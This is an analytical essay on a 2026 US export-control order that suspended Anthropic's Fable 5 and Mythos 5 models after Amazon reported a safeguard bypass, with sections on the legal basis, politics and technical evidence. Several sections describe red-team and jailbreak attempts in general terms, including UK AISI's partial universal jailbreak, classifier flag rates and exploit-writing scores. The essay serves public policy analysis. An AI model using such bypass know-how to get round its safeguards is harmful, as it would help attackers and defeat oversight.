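At a House hearing in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about Jassy's reported role in the decision. According to S&P Global, Kessler said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When she asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to CAISI.

Other officials described checks within the government. One told Politico that the White House had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". Another told Axios that the government carried out its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. Neither account gives the dates or results of the tests. Any examination of the bypass before the letter must have been quick, because Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon. Kessler may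 have been referring mainly to earlier work on what Mythos models could do. The government had also reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

That review complicates the administration's case. Some people close to Anthropic said the government had raised no objection to the release, and others said it had explicitly approved it. Officials could still change their minds when Amazon brought them new evidence. But some officials also told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 executive order. That accusation is harder to understand because the voluntary procedure for new models did not yet exist, although several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to the company that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

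Kessler nevertheless linked the controls to that order. He told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the path set out in the order. When the controls ended on June 30, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Both men described government consent as something a developer needs, although the executive order had made participation voluntary. Their remarks do not prove that officials set out in June to create an approval system.

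## The case against the restrictions

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to keep a dangerous model off the market, but objected to the test officials applied to Fable 5 and to how they made the decision. Security professionals and trade specialists also objected to the damage from the restrictions, and some commentators doubted that security was the real reason for them. These arguments don't depend on one another, and some are much stronger than others.

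### A standard no model could meet

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. It argued that a policy of recalling any developer's model over one such jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at the leading companies.

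AI Village agreed. The group has run public red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference, one of them with the Department of Defense taking part. It said it understood Lutnick's worry that determined attackers can get past safeguards, but its *On Fable and Export Controls* called this a fundamental limitation of language models and said that no regulator could consistently require perfect resistance.

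The administration can reply that it never asked for perfection. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. On that account, a company had to fix a known bypass or withdraw the model until it did, and officials applied this rule only to models as capable as Mythos. The rule would have stopped very few releases in June 2026, but it would stop more as other companies reached that level, which Anthropic expected within 6 to 12 months.

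The rule is more reasonable if developers can repair a bypass quickly. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert Anthropic showed the Amazon report to, thought this bypass had no meaningful fix. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, so blocking them would make the model worse at fixing software. She was partly right, since Anthropic later trained a classifier against the technique but expected it to also block more harmless coding requests, according to CyberScoop.

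Anthropic also emphasized the word "narrow". A narrow jailbreak may be enough for an attacker who needs only one kind of help, and the attacker can look for another when the first stops working. Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch such attackers, but its statement gave no figures for how quickly it catches them.

The company added that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This is the weakest part of its case, because a precautionary pause does not require proof of harm. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* noted that Anthropic had itself just called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". However, Anthropic was proposing that the whole industry slow down together, while the order stopped only one company.

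But precaution justifies only part of the June 12 letter. It supports restricting Fable 5, whose safeguards Amazon had bypassed. Mythos 5 had no such safeguards, so Amazon's finding gave officials no new reason to withdraw it. Their distrust of Anthropic's choice of partners might have been a reason, but they could have removed just the ones they distrusted.

### The missing procedure

Anthropic wanted any power to block a release to rest on a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the same complaint on rule-of-law grounds. Under that principle, rules should be public and known in advance, but the public learned of the order from Anthropic rather than the government, and AI companies had not been planning for export controls on a model already on sale. Officials should also act only where they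 clearly have authority, and lawyers dispute whether they had it here. Cato also argued that like cases should be treated alike, so if advanced hacking ability was the problem, other developers should have received letters too.

The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, argued that the Commerce Department had imposed the mandatory approval that the president had disclaimed ten days earlier, in his executive order of June 2, and with less process than the voluntary scheme would have had. It also worried that any later administration could use the same method against any company that became inconvenient.

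Part of this criticism has a good answer, because Congress had passed no statute of the kind Anthropic wanted. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, criticized the whole system on this point, arguing that without a legislative framework the government can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions". An official who believed on June 12 that Fable 5 was dangerous had no established procedure to follow, and could only stretch an existing power or leave the model online. Some secrecy was also sensible, because publishing a working bypass helps attackers.

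But this answer explains only why officials turned to export law, not why Lutnick gave Anthropic no written account of the problem. A confidential technical annex would have let the company's engineers and the government's testers argue about the same evidence without revealing anything to attackers. The objection about process is the strongest one, because it applies even if the bypass was serious.

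The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the order was badly justified but saw one benefit in it. He wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #2* that it had shown the government will act when it thinks it must, even if this does great economic and political damage, something that people who want stronger AI regulation had often doubted. He also argued that officials should work out how to intervene competently before they next need to, or they will do it badly again.

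### The open letter from security professionals

On June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on a website called Free Fable. *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Virginia Business, reported more than 50 signatures, and SC Media later counted 126. At least 26 of the signatories were current or former heads of security, and 21 were chief executives. The signatories included Joe Levy, who runs the security firm Sophos; Sandra McLeod, Zoom's security chief; and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer.

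The signatories asked the government to lift the order. They wanted regulators to consult industry and academia in future and to make AI rules democratically, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026). They also wanted enforcement to be open and to give companies time to fix problems, and restrictions to be no wider than public safety requires.

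They argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the bypass had let Fable 5 do nothing worse than review code for security. They also said that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind. In their view, the order had therefore taken the best tools from people who repair software while doing little to hinder attackers.

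Moussouris, who also signed, argued that the restrictions hurt defenders because a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix is most valuable to the people who do that work every day. As a precedent, she pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among dozens of countries. In 2013 it added controls on "intrusion software" in language so broad that they also covered researchers reporting flaws and teams responding to break-ins. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work. AI Village was more worried about the developers of open-source software, many of whom are not US citizens. These developers increasingly rely on AI coding agents because attackers now exploit newly reported flaws much sooner than they used to.

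Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, said that the letter's statements "contradict each other". Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, complained that some signatories were playing down hacking abilities they had earlier described as a threat.

Korman has a point. Joshua Saxe, a signatory and chief technology officer of Abundant Security, told Reuters that Mythos was "almost definitely" the best model for finding security bugs, but only an incremental advance on others already available. These claims are consistent, but they imply that defenders lost only an incremental advantage. The loss lasted less than three weeks, and most defenders had never had Mythos 5. They had Fable 5, whose classifiers blocked so much routine security work that, as the signatories themselves wrote, security professionals were joking about it on launch day. Neither Moussouris nor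 AI Village estimated how many flaws went unfixed because of the shutdown.

Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers. That is true of a ban that attackers can ignore, but once Anthropic had switched off Fable 5, attackers could not use it either, and both sides still had every other model. The shutdown favoured attackers only if they had a comparable private model, and the signatories thought that the Chinese government probably did.

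Most of the letter's signatories had not seen the evidence. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. Stamos, who had spoken with those involved, told Reuters that Anthropic and the company behind the finding disagreed about how serious it was. The letter is good evidence that experienced defenders wanted the models back, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless. Its strongest argument is that the Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5.

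### Chips for China and customers for Chinese models

Christopher Padilla, assistant secretary of commerce for export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He considered the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed and too complex, but predictable enough for industry to plan around, unlike controls imposed by a letter on a Friday evening.

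His stronger objection was that the policy was inconsistent. The same bureau that stopped Fable 5 had a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China "in exchange for a cut of the take", his phrase for the government's share of the proceeds. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" for a similar reason: the administration was loosening chip controls on a rival while cutting off allies that were already using Mythos to find flaws.

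The two policies can be partly reconciled. A buyer of chips still has to train a capable model, which takes time and skill, while a user with a working jailbreak gets the model's help at once. Even if the policies are inconsistent, that shows only that at least one of them is wrong, so someone who thinks the chip sales are reckless could still support the June 12 order. Padilla did not support the order, and thought the combination was bad for both competitiveness and security.

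In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Ball also said that the administration's willingness to remove the best models from all foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed that officials no longer cared about their programme to promote American AI abroad. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) made much the same criticism of the reversal on June 30. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns that also affect allies.

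The timing suggests that the controls may have pushed users towards Chinese models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a strong open model, in mid-June, while Fable 5 was offline. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, a republished Nikkei Asia article, used data from OpenRouter, a service through which more than 8 million users switch between AI models. In the last week of June, OpenRouter users ran 25 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models process) through Chinese models, more than double the figure at the end of May and 78% more than they ran through American models.

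The same data give reasons to doubt that the order drove customers to Chinese models. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter several times since February, well before the order. The Chinese models GLM, from Z.ai, and Kimi cost about a twentieth as much per token as Anthropic's latest models, and OpenRouter expected cheap but powerful open models to keep gaining usage. Coinbase, the article's main example of an American company that switched, said it had cut its AI spending nearly in half. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it went offline, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and they could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8. The figures also sort usage by the model's country of origin, not the user's, so they cannot show that foreign customers in particular left.

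Events after the ban also support this argument. Fable 5 returned on July 1, but Chan and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Meet the American techies who don't care where 'good enough' AI models come from* that in late July the five most popular models on OpenRouter over the previous month were all Chinese. The users they interviewed talked mostly about cost, so lasting distrust of American suppliers is only a possible explanation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-rating company Arena, told them that restricting an American model "can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor". The evidence supports little more than the claim that restrictions can create such an opening.

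Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made the claim more cautiously in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), saying that foreign users will find Chinese models an attractive back-up for some applications. He added that no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

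### Whether security was a pretext

The June 12 order came less than four months after President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, so people wondered whether he was targeting the company again. Three days after the shutdown, Combs (2026) asked in a headline, *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that even if the jailbreak was a legitimate concern, the order "still smacks of an ongoing vendetta" against the company and Amodei.

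Several facts support him. Defense Secretary Hegseth gloated in a post the day after the order that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever" and that every passing day proved it right, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026). Officials restricted no other developer, although Anthropic said that rival models could find the same flaws. Trump issued the February directive and reportedly authorised the June restriction too. In August a federal judge found that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation had been retaliation. Calvert's *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026) treats the ruling as a warning about flimsy security allegations against businesses.

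The evidence against a revenge motive is at least as good. The complaint about Fable 5 came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's own investors. The judge's ruling concerned the Pentagon, not the Commerce Department. The NSA, a Pentagon agency, had reportedly pushed for controls before the release, but it was also using Mythos and stood to lose from a feud. Shanahan himself agreed that Anthropic and the Pentagon had been moving towards reconciliation. Within ten days of the order, Trump said the company had "behaved very responsibly", according to PYMNTS's *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat* (2026). His administration lifted the controls on June 30, probably sooner than a government seeking revenge would have.

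Sacks denied that the earlier dispute played any part, but the blogger Manton Reece (2026), who summarised his post, wrote that "surely the mistrust between everyone does influence these decisions". Mistrust seems the most likely connection between the dispute and the restrictions. Officials who already disliked Anthropic may have taken Amodei's technical objections as defiance and chosen a harsher measure than they would have used against a company they trusted. A writer at Lawfare put much of the blame on Anthropic, arguing that it repeatedly ignored the administration's preferences and made an enemy of the White House for no reason.

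Some of the administration's harshest critics left open whether the order was politically motivated. Ball wrote that he couldn't tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief against the Pentagon's designation, conceded that the controls might be "simply a misguided security measure", but also accused the government of repeatedly singling Anthropic out. The public evidence neither establishes nor rules out a political motive.

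## What the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards showed

The administration and Anthropic disagreed most sharply about what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. The published evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the researchers could have obtained the same from weaker models. Officials were worried about what a more determined attacker might obtain, and there is much less published evidence about that.

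### The contents of the Amazon report

Amazon has not published its report, but Anthropic and Katie Moussouris have described its contents. According to Anthropic, the researchers bypassed the safeguards, and Fable 5 then identified software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic had described the flaws as minor, relatively simple and previously known.

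According to Moussouris's article for Luta Security, the researchers used open-source programs with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, along with new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They also tested Mythos and Opus models, and they did several steps by hand. Kahn wrote in Fortune on June 15 that an attacker could potentially follow the same steps.

This was a fairly easy test, because a model's training data may include descriptions of a catalogued vulnerability, and a planted one is usually simpler than a flaw that has survived years of expert review. Kahn wrote that the bypass, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock the most alarming ability of Mythos models, which is to find flaws and combine them into an attack without help. Fox Business claimed instead that the workaround was complete, but nobody has published evidence for this.

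Anthropic chose Moussouris and she campaigned against the order, so she is not a neutral witness. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. According to an Axios source whom Kahn cites, the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", and her involvement may have made the dispute worse. That objection concerns her politics and does not identify an error in her description.

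### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic spent the two weeks after the order reviewing the report with the government, Amazon and others, and tested whether less capable models could do the same things. It said that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also said that every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. These included the same three models, as well as Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

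Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the demonstration cannot have required much skill. Opus 4.8 answers most of the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, so a user whose request was blocked would usually still have reached a model that could find the same flaws.

Anthropic ran the comparison itself, had the most to gain from the result and published only a summary. It did not say how much help the testers gave or how many attempts each model needed, so a model that "could" find a flaw may have found it every time or once in twenty tries. Anthropic said that "every" model reproduced the exploit code but only that "many" found the flaws, so some of the smaller models may have missed flaws that Fable 5 found. The result for exploit code also rests on a single vulnerability.

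Neither Amazon nor CAISI appears to have published its own test results. Amazon's researchers also ran an Opus model, so their report may contain a comparison that Anthropic did not make, but Moussouris does not give separate results for each model. In their open letter, the security professionals said several of the same models could do similar work, but most signatories were judging from general experience, not from the report.

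On June 26, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still described the severity of the bypass as contested. It proposed that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each newly reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it against models from across the industry. Published results from such a test would have settled much of the argument about Fable 5.

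Anthropic's narrow claim is probably true, because Amazon and the government both had the evidence and neither has publicly contradicted it. CyberScoop also observed that existing models could already scan code and explain how to exploit the flaws they found.

Anthropic stopped blocking much of this work when it released a successor, Fable 5.1, on September 1. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its abilities and safety tests, any user may ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. In some cases, it may also write inputs that demonstrate a flaw. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which attackers more often have to study software. Most of what Amazon obtained through a bypass in June is therefore allowed with Fable 5.1. Other models had also improved by September, so this does not prove that blocking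 this work in June was a mistake.

### What a broader bypass could have unlocked

Anthropic measured Fable 5's outputs in one set of tests, while officials feared what the model might produce next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published at the June launch, shows why this difference matters by comparing Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which is in effect Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards.

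| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known vulnerability from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw that crashes a program, with no clues | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Turn a known Firefox flaw into a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The two models performed similarly at reproducing known flaws, but Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often at writing working exploits. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines malicious code, so the last row overstates the danger to a real user. The gap between the models is still large. Amazon's known and planted flaws fall mostly in the area where the models are similar, so it is unsurprising that weaker models could match Fable 5 there. Their success provides almost no information about the exploit-writing ability behind the safeguards.

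UK AISI's tests of that underlying ability give some idea of what an attacker might gain from a universal jailbreak. Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and the institute judged it capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks once it had a way in. The model did not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and nobody was defending any of the simulated networks. The results show a serious capability but fall well short of proving that the model could take down a power grid.

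It remains unknown whether Amazon's technique would have worked on harder code, since Anthropic compared the models on the reported flaws. If the technique had also let Fable 5 search well-studied software for flaws that no other model could find, the bypass would have been much more serious than the reported examples suggest. Anthropic made the same distinction when it explained its safeguards after Fable 5's return. It considers a search low-risk if other models can find the flaw, and tries to block searches for flaws that they cannot, though a classifier can hardly determine in advance which kind a search will turn up.

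Anthropic's classifiers offer partial protection because they check a conversation as it goes on, so a long, difficult search gives them more chances to intervene. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on exploit writing without attempting a jailbreak, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. They flagged them after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done a fair amount of work first. No one has published a test of Amazon's technique on harder targets.

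### How close testers had come

Officials' fear also depended on how likely a broader bypass was. Anthropic said on June 12 that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, without finding a universal jailbreak.

The public bounty behind the 1,000-hour figure used Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself. Participants made roughly 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on one of the simpler tasks. A smaller private contest used Fable 5 and received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Anthropic acknowledged that participants could not automate their attacks through its API or go back to an earlier point after a block, as real attackers might.

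Other results were mixed. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 under that model's normal safeguards. But Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, exploited a Firefox vulnerability using Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The firm needed five days just to adapt its approach to the launch version of those safeguards, and it did not find a universal jailbreak. Its bypass was narrow but went further than the one Amazon reported, and Anthropic had disclosed it three days before the order.

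UK AISI came closest to a universal jailbreak, and it tested the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, including how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to take several steps of a malicious task. The team could not reliably get it to complete a long task, but was modifying the attack and thought the new version might succeed. The institute called these interim results from a compressed testing period and warned against ranking Fable 5's safeguards against those of other models by how long the jailbreaks took.

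Anthropic can cite this test as evidence that a skilled government team, testing the final safeguards, could not reliably get Fable 5 to carry out a long attack. A supporter of the order can answer that the team got as far as it did in about two days, and that a foreign intelligence service would have no deadline. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand only "several days of continuous attack" by top experts.

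The UK AISI result is better evidence for the administration's fear than anything known about the Amazon report. It also makes two of Anthropic's later statements look too reassuring. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that outside red-teaming organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks". Anthropic's June 12 statement dropped that qualification, although UK AISI's jailbreak may already have worked on a wide range of single questions. On June 30, Anthropic wrote that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were all minor. That is hard to reconcile with a jailbreak that sometimes produced several malicious steps, unless Anthropic was counting only reports made after the launch.

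Still, progress towards a universal jailbreak was a weak reason to single out Fable 5. CNAS notes that in April UK AISI needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which remained on sale. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, had found vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested, even though the best safeguards were becoming much harder to break. The administration's best reply is that GPT-5.5 had weaker cyber capabilities for a jailbreak to expose. In the exploit-writing test, Mythos 5 scored 78% and GPT-5.5 scored 34%.

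### CAISI's verdict and the months since

According to Anthropic's June 30 post, CAISI researchers tested both the original safeguards and the version with a new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their verdict on the original safeguards is awkward for the administration, because Kessler later named CAISI as the body responsible for analysing the model.

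But the public knows of this verdict only through Anthropic. CAISI does not appear to have published its own statement, and Anthropic gave no details of the tests or when they took place. The phrase also doesn't settle whether the safeguards were strong enough, because safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still too weak for the model they restrict. The order is difficult to defend on technical grounds if CAISI reached this view before June 12, but if it did so afterwards, officials may simply have learned more.

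No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 appears to have become public since. Soon after the release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, but OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the method only got around refusals in conversation and left the classifiers working. On June 30, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's September system card makes the weaker claim that the company has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. To count as critical on Anthropic's proposed scale, a jailbreak would normally have to be universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that took specialists months to develop might not qualify. Criminals or intelligence agencies with such a jailbreak would also have good reason to keep it secret.

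Outside testers examined Fable 5.1 before its release. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, and obtained working exploits in four sessions only by using a second, weaker model for critical parts of the work. Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI was not among the testers. UK AISI was the team that had made the most progress against Fable 5.

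## Whether export law reaches access to an AI model

The Commerce Department restricted the models under export law, which no agency had used before to control access to an AI model. Three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), though he had not yet seen the letter. After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review called the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

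The order is lawful as applied to ordinary users of Fable 5 only if four conditions all hold, so a challenger has to win on only one. The EAR must cover the model, and answering a prompt must count as exporting the model. At least one of the two powers Lutnick cited must allow a worldwide licence requirement, and the exception for published software must not apply.

### Whether a model is controlled technology

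The EAR cover goods, software and technology. ECRA defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, according to Mayer Brown. Plans for a missile engine clearly qualify, but a language model is harder to classify.

Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the cleanest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both describe the rule as rescinded by June 2026, but BIS did not formally remove the control until November, so it was still in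 the regulations, though unenforced, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

Lutnick did not use it. His letter named the two models, not their weights, and Mayer Brown thinks this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. The firm also points out that the letter did not identify any item that the models are necessary for developing, producing or using. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but it dates from 1996 or earlier, so its drafters were almost certainly not thinking of AI models like Claude.

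Rozenshtein suggests a second legal argument, based on the model's answers. The EAR already cover some equipment and software for carrying out cyberattacks. If Fable 5 tells a user how to build or operate such software, the answer itself may count as "technology", and Anthropic has certainly delivered it to the user. The government would then not have to show that the user received the model. Mayer Brown also says the letter can be read more narrowly, to mean that BIS was concerned with the models' offensive cyber outputs and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

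Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter does not mention outputs or any controlled item that those outputs would help someone make. The journal adds that an output does not exist until a user asks for it, so a ban on access restricts only potential outputs.

Even if the theory about outputs is right, most of what people get from Fable 5, such as a contract summary or a fix for a web page, is not controlled technology under any reading of the law. A rule about dangerous answers would normally require Anthropic to block them, which its classifiers already tried to do. Rozenshtein therefore argues that the government could justify a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution, by showing that the safeguards were inadequate. The technical dispute over the bypass would then have become part of the legal dispute in court. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak would have helped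 the government's case, while CAISI's reported praise for the safeguards would have weakened it.

The government would probably win on this first point, at least for the weights. Its difficulty is that almost nobody outside Anthropic receives them.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When someone uses Fable 5, the prompt travels to a data centre that runs the model, and text comes back. The user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

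BIS addressed this kind of arrangement in a 2009 advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how the rules apply. It concluded that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed that position in 2014. Mayer Brown counts a third opinion, from 2011, and writes that industry has relied widely on all three, which were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency's historic position was that a company could let foreigners use software on an American server without exporting anything, provided they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

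BIS also addressed the meaning of "release" in a 2016 rule discussed in the Harvard Law Review. It said that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology inside it, and that potential access to technology alone does not either, because it reveals nothing.

The table shows how these rules and opinions applied to controlled items before June 12. Object code is the compiled form of a program, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read.

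| What the foreign person receives | Inside the United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Deemed export | Export |
| Model weights | Probably a deemed export | Probably an export |
| Object code | Not a deemed export | Export |
| Remote use of software, with no download | No export | No export |

Anthropic's customers fit the last row, while foreign employees who handle the weights fit the second. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein thought applying it to them might be counterproductive, because it could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

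Harvard Law Review expects the government to cite distillation as grounds for moving customers out of the last row. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of distilling Claude. If someone can build a partial copy of a model from enough of its answers, giving them access could amount to handing over the technology gradually.

The essay's reply is that programmers can also recover source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. On this argument, if the possibility of recovering source code does not count as a release, the possibility of distillation should not either.

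That comparison helps the case of an Indian engineer who uses Fable 5 in Seattle, but it hardly helps that of a user in Toronto, because sending object code to Canada is an export. The government's own opinions on remote access are a larger problem for its case on users abroad. Distillation also takes far more questions than a typical customer asks, so it would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a licence requirement for every foreign user.

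A better argument for the government starts from the purpose of technology controls, which is to stop the spread of know-how. An engineer who explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague releases technology even without handing over a document. A model that explains how to attack a network does something similar, which makes it quite different from the rented computing power that BIS considered in 2009. BIS can also change its position, since advisory opinions are not statutes. But this argument again covers only the answers that contain controlled know-how. It also doesn't justify BIS using a private letter that gave no reasons to abandon a position that a whole industry relied on.

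Congress was meanwhile considering whether to give BIS the power that the letter relied on. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items under its control. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a judgment by legislators that BIS needs more authority, and Rozenshtein largely agrees.

The bill alone is weak evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt about existing law rather than to fill a gap in it, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 cannot change what Congress enacted in 2018. It carries more weight because it agrees with what BIS had told companies since 2009. Two House members still made the same assumption two weeks after the June 12 order, when they introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, and said that existing controls did not adequately address foreigners who rent American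 chips through the cloud, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that export law is hard to apply to model access because it was designed for the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another. Regulators know what was exported when a company sends a file abroad, but when anyone can query a model at any time, it is unclear whether the export would be the weights, the act of answering or the capability.

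The claim that export law covers access to a model is the weakest point in the government's case. To agree, a court would have to accept either that users receive the model even though no part of it is sent to them, or that the danger in some answers justifies requiring a licence for every answer.

### Whether section 744.22 covers every foreign person

Section 744.22, the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports once it finds an unacceptable risk of diversion to a listed country. Mayer Brown thinks the models' publicly reported offensive abilities give that finding a factual basis.

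The regulation can reasonably apply to exports to other countries too, because diversion usually passes through a third country. For example, a company in one country may buy chips for a customer in another.

But Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in every country, whatever they wanted the model for. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using section 744.22 in that way. The limit to "specific" exports is also a problem for the government, because the letter specified the two models but not the buyers, places or uses. If the chance that some customer might pass a product on were enough, BIS could demand a worldwide licence for almost anything useful to a spy, and the list of countries would hardly matter.

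The government could argue that a narrower order would have failed because Anthropic could not tell Fable 5's users apart, but that argument does not apply to the known users of Mythos 5. A judge might also have upheld the licence requirement for the listed countries and struck down the rest. That would have been nearly a complete victory for Anthropic, which already did not offer the models in China.

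### Interim controls and the questions from Congress

Lutnick's other power, to set interim controls on emerging technologies, comes from ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)). One of the statute's examples of an interim control is informing a person that an export needs a licence. Lutnick did this, so the wording favours him on this point.

Before the department controls a technology, the government is supposed to have identified it as emerging and essential, through a process that involves several agencies and gives the public notice. The government may not have identified Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or models like them, in this way.

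Four House members, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, put that question to Lutnick on June 18. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), contained 12 questions. The members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process. They also asked what facts supported the fear of military-intelligence use, which tests the department had relied on, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem.

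Another question was whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same worrying capability, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. The law is unclear about which standard to use. Hoefer writes that officials could restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do, or restrict any model with a dangerous capability, however common. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models matters a great deal under the first standard but very little under the second. Hoefer notes that the government has published no rule about which CAISI test results lead to which restrictions.

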